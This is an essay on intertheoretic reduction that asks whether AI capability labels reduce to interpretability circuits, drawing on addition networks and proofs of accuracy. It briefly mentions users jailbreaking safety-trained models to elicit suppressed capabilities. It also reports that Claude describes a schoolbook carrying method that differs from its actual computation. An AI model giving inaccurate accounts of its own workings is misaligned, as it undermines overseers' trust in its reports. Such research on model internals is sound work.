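# Models of intertheoretic reduction and the relation between AI capabilities and neural network circuits

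## What are capability labels, circuits and intertheoretic reduction?

Intertheoretic reduction is a relation between two theories in which one explains the laws of the other, as the theory of molecular motion explains the laws of heat. Philosophers of science have developed several models of it, mostly with physics and psychology in mind. The question of whether one description reduces to another now also comes up in artificial intelligence, because evaluators report what a neural network can do, while interpretability researchers study the inside of the network and report which parts do it.

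One small network shows the two descriptions side by side. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network to add five-digit numbers. An evaluator would test it on a large batch of sums and report a score, which Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, put at 99%. An interpretability researcher would report how the network arrives at, say, the thousands digit of the answer. One component adds the two thousands digits and ignores carries. Another checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry or sum to exactly 9, and another checks whether the tens digits produce a carry. A later stage combines the three results into the digit that the network prints. (Quirke and Barez inferred this last step and did not confirm it by experiment.)

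The researcher's description explains both the high score and one kind of error. In 445 + 555, the carry starts in the units column and must pass through two columns that sum to 9 before it reaches the thousands. None of the three components uses the units column when the network computes the thousands digit, so the network misses the carry. In 45 + 55, the carry crosses only one such column, and the network gets the sum right. Whether this kind of description reduces the claim that the network can add depends on what the claim means, what exactly the researcher has found, and what reduction requires.

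### What evaluators measure

A capability label is a term such as "addition" or "factual recall" that people apply to a model because of how it behaves on tasks. For example, an evaluator might write "can add" next to a 99% score. The label usually refers to a construct, which is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody observes directly. Arithmetic ability is a construct, and evaluators infer it from the number of correct sums, which they can observe.

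Inferring the construct from the observation requires assumptions about the test taker. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that tests designed for people rest on assumptions about human cognition that may not hold for a language model. A pupil who gets 99 out of 100 five-digit sums right almost certainly knows how to carry and would also get 445 + 555 right. The one-layer network gets the same score without that skill, because random sums rarely contain long runs of carries.

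Millière and Buckner use the example of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. Kosinski found in 2023 that the language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of false belief. Ullman then made slight changes to the test items that still required the same inference, and performance dropped markedly. Test scores are based on inputs and outputs, and very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

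### What interpretability researchers find

Nearly all recent language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. A component's activations are the numbers it produces while the network processes an input. They change with the input, while the network's weights stay the same once training ends.

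Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between token positions: it computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one and copies over a weighted mix of what those positions hold. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on a single position and transforms whatever has arrived there. Both read from a shared state, the residual stream, and write their outputs back to it, as *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for interpretability experiments, describes the arrangement. Writing means adding. If h(l) is the state after layer l, a(l) the output of that layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP, then

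h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the network is to produce that token next. Even a small language model like GPT-2 small (2019) has many parts. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads and twelve MLP layers in it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how a much larger transformer, Meta's Llama3-8B, does arithmetic. When the prompt is a sum followed by an equals sign, three attention heads each copy one part of the sum (the first number, the plus sign or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. MLPs in the second half of the network then raise the logit of the right answer.

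Researchers cannot establish how a network performs a task by reading its activations alone, because a component may carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, though the pond does nothing with it. Asking the model how it performed the task is also unreliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

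So researchers intervene on the network, most simply by ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing how the network's behavior changes. When Quirke and Barez ablated the attention head that they took to add the digits in a column, the network's average error on sums without carries (its "loss") rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. Ablation can also show at which layers a kind of component matters. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes an experiment on three-digit addition that switched off attention in every layer from some starting point to the end of the network. This destroyed accuracy when the starting point was layer 16 or earlier but barely changed it when the starting point was layer 17 or later, so by then the final position already had the information needed for the answer.

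The method used to disable a component affects the result. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn against setting activations to zero, because they seldom take that value in normal operation. If performance then drops, the component may have been important, or the unusual value may have disrupted later computations. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is less disruptive. Activation patching avoids the problem by inserting an activation that the network produced on another input.

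Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with a question about capitals. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Finally, the researcher reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one stored from the France run. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Berlin", the component holds information about the country, and the model uses that information to answer.

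By repeating this over many components, researchers arrive at a circuit: a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behavior. Hanna and colleagues ask for the smallest such subset, which they put at generally no more than 5% of the model, and they set two conditions. Ablating the circuit must destroy the behavior, and ablating everything else must leave it intact. Nikankin and colleagues measure how well a circuit meets the latter condition by its faithfulness,

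F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing)),

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, and "circuit", "nothing" and "model" say which components keep their real activations while averages replace the rest. For addition in Llama3-8B, six attention heads together with the MLP layers reach 0.97. It is easy to misread this as a test score. Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the figure tells how much of the model's success the circuit carries and leaves its mistakes out of account.

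Measured faithfulness also varies with the method. Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a later five-digit addition network and averaged out the others, and the network retained 94% of its accuracy. With a harsher form of ablation, it retained 62%. A random set of 48 nodes retained none of the accuracy under either method, which is good evidence that the circuit is more than an artifact of the procedure, even if its exact score is unreliable. Some small networks give nearly perfect results. *Assign and Add* (2026) isolates a subnetwork for modular addition (clock arithmetic) that gets 99.94% of the sums right by itself.

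Researchers can locate a circuit without knowing what it computes. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama3-8B adds with a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and the neurons' many small effects on the logits combine to produce the right answer. They report similar results for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied those two models and Llama3.1-8B, and describe one algorithm rather than many heuristics. They argue that GPT-J represents a number by its position on a line and on several circles, like the hands of a clock. Attention heads move the representations of the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the same kind of representation for the sum, and later MLPs use it to produce the answer.

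Patching experiments provide causal evidence for the clock-like description of numbers. Patching in the complete activation for a number raised the logit of the correct sum by up to 8.34, and patching in only the clock-like description of that activation raised it by up to 7.21. The two accounts may be compatible, since one describes the neurons and the other describes what they jointly represent. The difference matters for a reduction, which has to state what explains the capability, because a list of heads and layers does not yet do that.

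### What reduction is

The word "reduction" comes from the Latin *reducere*, to bring back. Saying that heat reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules means that one can trace facts about heat back to facts about molecules in motion. For example, a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when heated, because heating makes its molecules move faster, and faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often.

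Reduction requires more than dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of someone who accepts that a state of the body is more fundamental than a pain but denies that the pain reduces to it. A reductionist also holds that the reduced thing is nothing "over and above" what it reduces to, in the philosopher J.J.C. Smart's phrase, or requires that the lower level explain the higher one. Similarly, whatever a network does depends on its weights and input, but it doesn't follow that its capabilities reduce to its circuits.

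Philosophers disagree about whether reduction relates theories or properties. Some say it relates theories. For example, thermodynamics, the theory of heat, reduces to statistical mechanics, the theory of large numbers of molecules. The higher-level theory is then the reduced theory (T_R) and the lower-level one the reducing theory (T_B). Others say it relates properties, so that heat reduces to molecular energy and water to H₂O. Patricia Churchland holds that claims about properties are derivative, and that water reduces to H₂O only because everyday chemistry reduces to scientific chemistry. Her opponents hold that claims about the reduction of theories derive from claims about the reduction of properties.

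For neural networks, this dispute affects what a reduction must show. If theories must be reduced before properties can be, then reducing an ability such as addition to a circuit requires a theory of capabilities for the circuit to explain. If properties can be reduced first, it may be enough to show that having the ability in this network is the same thing as having a circuit that works in a certain way.

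Reductions also differ in whether they keep the thing reduced. A conservative reduction keeps it, so heat is as real as the molecular motion it reduces to, and physicists still talk about heat. Replacement discards it, as when chemists adopted the oxygen theory of combustion and gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought was released in burning. Some philosophers count replacement as an extreme form of reduction, while others don't consider it reduction at all.

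The history of heat contains both outcomes. An older theory held that heat was a fluid called caloric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* lists it, along with phlogiston, among the theories that their successors overthrew. Scientists rejected the caloric theory but kept the concept of heat. Researchers could likewise keep a capability label after rejecting a theory of what it describes. They might give up the idea that a network adds the way a pupil does and still say, correctly, that it adds.

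A conservative reduction supports a capability label and can also show where it holds. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity partly because general relativity explains why it works so well and under what conditions. A circuit could support "can add" in the same way, by showing which sums the network will get right. Replacement would instead mean that the evaluator should stop using the label and report something else. The one-layer network can be described either way. One can say that it adds, except where a carry has to run too far, or that it never added and only combined neighboring columns in a way that usually gives the sum. The experiments are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on one's account of reduction.

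Five accounts have shaped the debate. For Ernest Nagel, a reduction derives the laws of the reduced theory, T_R, from the reducing theory, T_B, using bridge laws that connect the terms of the two. Kenneth Schaffner allows for errors in T_R by deriving a corrected version, T_R*, which must closely resemble the original and predict better. The new wave reductionists, among them Clifford Hooker and Paul Churchland, build a counterpart of T_R in the vocabulary of T_B. The closer the match, the more of the entities and properties in T_R they retain. John Bickle's "ruthless" reductionism takes its standard from laboratory neuroscience, where experimenters intervene on cells and molecules and track the effect on behavior. In Jaegwon Kim's functional reduction, one defines a property by its causal role and then looks for its realizer, the lower-level structure that plays this role in a given kind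 of system.

Three questions bring out how these accounts differ when one applies them to networks:

1. What does the account relate to what: theories, properties, or something else?
2. What links the two sides?
3. What happens to the capability label?

On Nagel's account, reducing heat means relating the laws of thermodynamics to those of statistical mechanics. A bridge law ties temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules, and the reduction does not eliminate heat. It is harder to say what theory would be reduced in the case of the addition network, since "can add" and a score of 99% do not look much like a theory with laws of its own.

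## Can a capability be derived from a circuit by bridge laws?

Ernest Nagel proposed his model of reduction in 1949 and gave it its best-known form in *The Structure of Science* (1961). His definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the "experimental laws" of the reduced science follow from the reducing one, "and if it has an adequate theory, its theory as well". The reduced science therefore doesn't need a full theory. An experimental law is a generalization that people can test by observation, such as the law that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature. A capability claim can also be a testable generalization, such as "For every pair of inputs, the network answers with their sum", which is true of some small networks.

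### Nagel's model

Nagel treated a reduction as a deductive argument with the reduced theory as its conclusion:

T_B + bridge laws ⊢ T_R,

where ⊢ means "entails". The premises may also include auxiliary assumptions, for instance about the conditions under which a law holds. The model has two requirements. Derivability means that the laws of T_R follow logically from the premises. Connectability means that wherever T_R uses a term that T_B lacks, a bridge law links that term to the vocabulary of T_B.

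In a homogeneous reduction, T_B already contains every term of T_R, so there is nothing to bridge. Nagel's example was Galileo's law of falling bodies, which he derived from Newton's theory. (Strictly, only an approximation to Galileo's law follows, and in 1970 Nagel counted such approximations among the auxiliary assumptions.)

The reduction of heat is heterogeneous. Mechanics, applied to a gas of N molecules, gives

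pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩,

where p is the pressure, V the volume and ⟨E⟩ the molecules' average kinetic energy. No law about temperature can follow from this equation, because it does not contain the term. The bridge law ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT supplies it, with T for temperature and k for a constant. Substituting gives pV = NkT, a law that experimenters had found by measuring gases. Reducing "can add" to a circuit would also be heterogeneous, since a description of weights and activations does not mention answers or sums.

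Deduction preserves truth, which is the main attraction of the model. If the premises are true, T_R must be true too, so a successful reduction explains why T_R works and justifies continuing to use it.

Nagel allowed that a bridge law could be a statement true by the meaning of its terms, a convention that scientists adopt, or an empirical claim that experiments could refute. The law linking temperature to kinetic energy is hardly a matter of meaning, because people understood the word "temperature" long before they knew of molecules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel held that the bridge laws of any nontrivial reduction should be testable hypotheses. In 1970 he added that these laws state either that two properties are identical or that there is a lawful relation between the things the two terms apply to. An identity explains more than a lawful relation does, because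 if temperature in a gas is average kinetic energy, nobody needs to ask why the two always go together.

Critics have pointed out that derivation is too weak a requirement for reduction. Every theory follows from itself, so every theory would reduce to itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every theory would also reduce to any inconsistent theory. Two theories that entail each other would each reduce to the other, although reduction is supposed to run in one direction. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar also objects that Nagel put no limits on the auxiliary assumptions.

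Nagel's own "non-formal" conditions provide part of the reply. The theories and bridge laws must be well established, which excludes inconsistent theories because no evidence can establish a contradiction. The reducing theory must also suggest new research and add to or correct the accepted laws of the reduced science, which excludes self-reduction because no theory does this to itself. To explain why reduction runs in one direction, philosophers usually appeal to something beyond logic, such as the reducing theory's ability to account for more observations or give a truer picture of what exists. These replies seem sound to the extent that one accepts that logic alone no longer settles whether a reduction has succeeded.

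Sarkar's objection is more troublesome for neural networks. Anyone can run a small network on every input, record the outputs in a table, and add the table to the premises. The premises then entail "the network adds" no matter what the circuit is like. To reduce the capability to the circuit, a derivation must use facts about the circuit.

### A derivation for modular addition

The standard example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In addition modulo n, counting starts again from 0 on reaching n, as on a clock face, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

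Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the method that it had learned. The network first represents each input number a as a position on several circles, given by the sine and cosine of 2πfa/n. The frequency f determines how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wrap around the circle. This network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, in line with the identity

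cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. Finally, for each candidate answer c, the output weights turn the position of a + b back by c. The closer the result is to the circle's starting point, the higher the logit of c.

Nagel's schema then has these parts:

1. **Circuit law (T_B):** the logit of answer c is the sum, over the learned frequencies f, of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n).
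2. **Auxiliary assumption:** n is a prime number, and every f is a whole number between 1 and n − 1.
3. **Bridge law:** "the network answers c" means that c has the largest logit.
4. **Conclusion (T_R):** for every a and b, the network answers a + b modulo n.

The conclusion follows for any a and b from 0 to n − 1. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or n, so every cosine in the sum is 1 and the logit equals the number of frequencies, its highest possible value. If c is any other answer, a + b − c is not a multiple of n. Because n is prime and f is smaller than n, f(a + b − c) is not a multiple of n either, so every cosine is below 1. The right answer therefore has the largest logit, and by the bridge law the network gives that answer.

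The case n = 7 is small enough to write out. The logit depends only on how far c is from the right answer, counting around the clock in whichever direction is shorter:

| Distance from the right answer | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2. Frequency 1 alone gives it a logit of 1 and gives its neighbors, 1 and 3, logits of 0.623. Frequencies 2 and 3 also produce wrong answers with logits close to the right one's, but those answers are at different distances from 2. When the network adds the logits from all three frequencies, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

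The auxiliary assumption is necessary because, with n = 6 and frequency 2 alone, an answer that is off by 3 gets a logit of 1, the same as the right answer. The circuit law also cannot be derived from the fact that a network adds modulo 7, since a network that had memorized all 49 sums would give the same answers.

### Which premises are idealized

The circuit law weights every frequency equally, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate weight for each. The argument holds for any positive weights, so this difference does not affect it.

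A more serious idealization is that the law is exact. The fitted formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits. But variance is an average, so the unexplained part might still lift a wrong answer above the right one on a few inputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the formula's values, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The deviations therefore hurt performance on balance, and the derivation describes a network that adds slightly better than the trained one.

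The derivation needs a limit on how far the logits deviate from the formula. For n = 7 with three frequencies, the right answer leads by 3.5, so it still has the highest logit if every deviation is less than half of that, 1.75. With frequency 1 alone, the lead is 0.377 and the tolerance only 0.188. For n = 113, a network with a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a logit of 0.998 and the right answer a logit of 1, which leaves almost no room for error.

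The bridge law holds by convention, because the researchers take the largest logit as the network's answer. (Chatbots usually pick each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the logits, so their bridge law would have to include those probabilities.) A reduction whose only bridge law is a convention looks trivial by Nagel's standard. The reduction's empirical content lies in the circuit law, which experiments could have refuted. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed all the other frequencies, it fell by 70%.

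The circuit analysis also meets Nagel's demand for fertility. Networks trained on this task show "grokking", in which they memorize the training examples early and much later suddenly begin to get new ones right. Test scores alone would have shown no improvement for thousands of rounds of training and then a jump. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did using only the five frequencies and found that the circuit had formed gradually before the jump, which came while the network was losing its memorized answers. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that an account of grokking as competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit correctly predicted a further effect, "ungrokking", in which a network loses the ability to generalize.

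### Proofs of accuracy from circuits

Running the network on all 12,769 pairs would settle whether it adds correctly, but the circuit would play no part in the argument. For the circuit to play a part, researchers have to bound the deviations with less work than checking every input would take. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and proves that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof for a particular network consists of that theorem and a record of the program's run, and its length is roughly the number of operations in the run.

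This offers an answer to Sarkar's objection. A complete table of outputs still counts as a proof, but a very long one, and the circuit's contribution is the amount by which it shortens the proof. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes interpretability as compressing explanations of a model, using proofs to measure the compression.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. In the simple circuit they learned, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

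The team then compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simplified sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the mixed ones. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

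Shorter proofs than this gave much weaker guarantees. In one group of proofs, Gross and colleagues lumped together all numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for them. That cut the work to about 2²¹ operations, but the best guarantee fell to 70.2%. Further simplifications of the attention pattern lowered it to around 30%, and a few strategies gave practically no guarantee.

The guarantees are loose because a proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Four matrices together determine how much attention each number gets. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its single strongest pattern, which introduced only a small error in each. They had no account of how the four errors combine, so they had to assume the most harmful combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which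 made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks in which a single pattern described the attention scores more closely.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, this is a problem for Nagelian reduction in particular, because no set of laws much shorter than the weights would entail the capability, even though it would still depend entirely on the weights.

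In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) came closer to the derivation for modular addition. Their networks learned to give the result of applying two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, one after the other. There are 120 permutations and so 14,400 pairs. The proof starts from an idealized network that follows the proposed circuit exactly. It compares the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network with the largest possible difference between the idealized logits and the real ones. For every pair where the lead is greater, the real network must be right.

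All 100 networks had perfect accuracy. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these turned out not to have the proposed circuit, for example because some of the required neurons were missing, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in the explanation.

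An earlier explanation of the same kind of network led to a guarantee of 0% in every case, though interventions had not exposed its shortcomings. When Wu and colleagues repeated its proponents' interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still supported it. A tight guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for a circuit than a successful intervention. A loose one is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may be too pessimistic.

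The circuit law for modular addition had a gap of its own. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, without explaining how its neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a closely related network, which adds modulo 59. They found that each neuron works like one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under a curve. The exact area is

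∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k is 2πf/n, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is the cosine from the circuit law, so this is a step towards deriving that law from the weights instead of fitting it to the logits.

The actual error of the approximation was between 3% and 5%. Without going through every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Their calculation assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it ignores how gaps and overlaps between neighboring rectangles cancel out. A bound this large shows that the formula describes the MLP to some extent, but it does not yet prove that the network adds correctly.

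### How far the proofs have scaled

Each of these networks has a single layer and performs a task with a complete mathematical description. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such work still uses small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

The most direct attempt to go further is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which deals with a language model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Until then, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper shows how to construct one automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations in all layers into a common set of simpler features. The guarantee for the model as a whole is empty, though there are meaningful ones for individual MLP layers. Errors again accumulate:

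ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l−1) + δ(l).

Here ε(l) is the limit on the error after layer l, K(l) is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, and δ(l) is the new error that layer adds. If each layer can double a difference, an early error may grow sixteenfold over four layers. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once, because the proof treats each neuron as responding to only one.

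Other work has proved guarantees that are weaker than a law about everything a network does on a task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers and guarantees how an internal mechanism behaves on all inputs within a certain distance of a given input.

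In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the network instead. The task was to close a quotation with the kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2, removed its normalization steps and searched it for circuits. A circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of matching brackets, Somani found no exact circuit that left out any of the 144 attention heads. Somani then replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted the resulting model. In this rebuilt model, a circuit with three connections provably picks the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even under small disturbances to its final activations.

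The derivation is valid, but its premises are true of the rebuilt model, and a circuit law for that model does not explain how the original closes its quotations. Before the heads were replaced, disabling the two that Somani had selected left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct, so the original model could make most of these decisions without them.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the unexplained parts typically do instead of bounding the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on this for wide, untrained MLPs with random weights, whose average output can be calculated more efficiently than by running sample inputs. If the approach carries over to trained networks, it may give useful figures where proofs give none. But the result would no longer be a deduction in Nagel's sense. It would depend on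 an assumption about how errors usually combine, and it would give an expected accuracy with no guarantee for any particular input.

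## Do capability labels form a theory that could be reduced?

For the modular addition network, the reduced theory was one sentence: for every a and b, the network answers a + b modulo n. That was enough for a derivation, because every term has a fixed meaning and anyone can check the sentence against the network's outputs. The claim "the model can reason" is harder to use because it doesn't specify which problems it covers or how often the model may fail before the claim is false. Nagel's model of reduction requires a conclusion to derive, and it isn't obvious that this claim is one.

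### What a theory needs

When Nagel wrote, many philosophers of science held what later became known as the received view. On this view, a theory is a set of axioms in a formal language, and "correspondence rules" tie its theoretical terms, such as "electron", to things that people can observe. Lutz notes in *The Received View and Its Images* that this view provided the framework for accounts of reduction. According to *What's Wrong with the Received View on the Structure of Scientific Theories?*, critics such as Hilary Putnam objected that nobody can draw a satisfactory line between observational and theoretical terms. Lutz, however, thinks many criticisms misrepresent the view.

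Capability claims would fail this standard, but so would most of biology. A weaker standard requires terms with defined roles, general statements that connect them, and consequences that a test could contradict. "Adds modulo 113" meets it, though with only one general statement. Whether "can reason" meets it depends on what a capability label is.

### Labels as summaries of scores

On the most cautious view, "can reason" is shorthand for a list of results, such as 87 correct answers to 100 syllogisms. Such a list contains no law to derive, so Nagel's model of reduction doesn't apply. A circuit could still explain each answer separately.

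Some psychologists once took a similar view of their own tests. Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the specific outcome it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, replied that people use tests to make predictions about untried situations. A school counselor who gives a student an anxiety test wants to know how the student will cope with events that no study has covered. Similarly, evaluators who give a language model 100 syllogisms already know the answers and want to predict how the model will handle other problems.

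Even describing what the tests on a list have in common goes beyond the list, because it involves a guess about tests that nobody has given. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven subtests. Four of them (vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities) correlate, so the psychologist concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a puzzle with wooden blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to measure the same thing. This casts doubt on the conclusion, although none of the earlier scores has changed. "Can reason" is also a guess about tests that nobody has given, unless the evaluator means only the list.

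### Labels as conditional dispositions

In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed an account of what such a guess means. They say a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. The background conditions include how the tester words the prompt. They call being directed at a task "trying", without assuming that models have intentions.

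A tester can find out whether a model is trying to add by changing the input. Suppose the tester instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but a model that follows the instruction will still output 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24. It wasn't trying to add, so its correct answer isn't evidence that it can add. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

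This account makes several predictions. A model that has memorized the answers to a test should do badly on new questions of the same kind. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, it had the capability all along, so a fair comparison of two models gives each the prompt that suits it best. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly makes it less likely to try, so the capability should remain after the training and show up under an unusual prompt, as it does when users "jailbreak" a model.

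A capability claim of this kind is general and testable, so it could serve as an experimental law about one model. For example, "can add" is true of the five-digit addition network even though it gets 445 + 555 wrong. Its answer to that sum still depends on the digits, so it is trying to add and failing. Such failures are rare, so the network reliably succeeds when it tries. The circuit shows which sums the network gets wrong, which the law would leave out.

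Two features of the analysis cause trouble for a reduction. The model only has to succeed under some background conditions, so a failed test never quite refutes a capability claim, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behavior may not settle what best explains an output, in which case researchers may have to look at the circuit inside the model to help decide whether the label is true. Deriving the label from the circuit would then follow partly from the label's definition, so we would learn less from it than it seemed.

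Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. To handle this hard case, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action "practically available" to the model would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

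### Labels as parts of a network of laws

The conditional analysis deals with one task at a time. But when people call a model a good reasoner, they usually expect it to be good at other things too. Cronbach and Meehl built such expectations into the meaning of a construct. In their view, to make clear what anxiety is, one has to set out the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Its laws can link constructs to observations, constructs to each other, or observations to each other, and they may be statistical. A construct is scientifically acceptable only if at least some laws in its network involve observations.

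In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Taken alone, this correlation needs no interpretation. But a psychologist who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety also predicts that the scores will correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45 in the example) and with another anxiety scale (0.68). The scores should not correlate with social class or career goals, since that would suggest the test measures academic ambition.

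Cronbach and Meehl also use temperature to show how a vague construct can become precise. People first judged heat by touch. The height of a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch, but different observers read it the same way. It also followed more regular laws, such as a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas. The kinetic theory then explained why mercury expands when heated. Temperature already had a dense network of laws by the time physicists reduced it. Most capability labels are closer to the earlier stage, when people judged heat by touch.

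*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends this approach for language models and uses reasoning as its example. The network comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities with three levels. The bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as judging a syllogism or continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle level contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, each of which is a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which psychologists introduced to explain the correlations among the capabilities.

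An evaluator who follows this approach builds a benchmark for each task and checks that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task. The evaluator then combines the results into a reasoning score and compares the scores of many models. If the network is right, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which contradicts the network. The evaluator may conclude that one of the benchmarks is bad or that the human theory does not fit language models, but cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. Changing the network instead would change what "reasoning" means. The freedom to change it is awkward for a reduction, because if a derivation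 from circuits failed, researchers could always revise the network until it succeeded.

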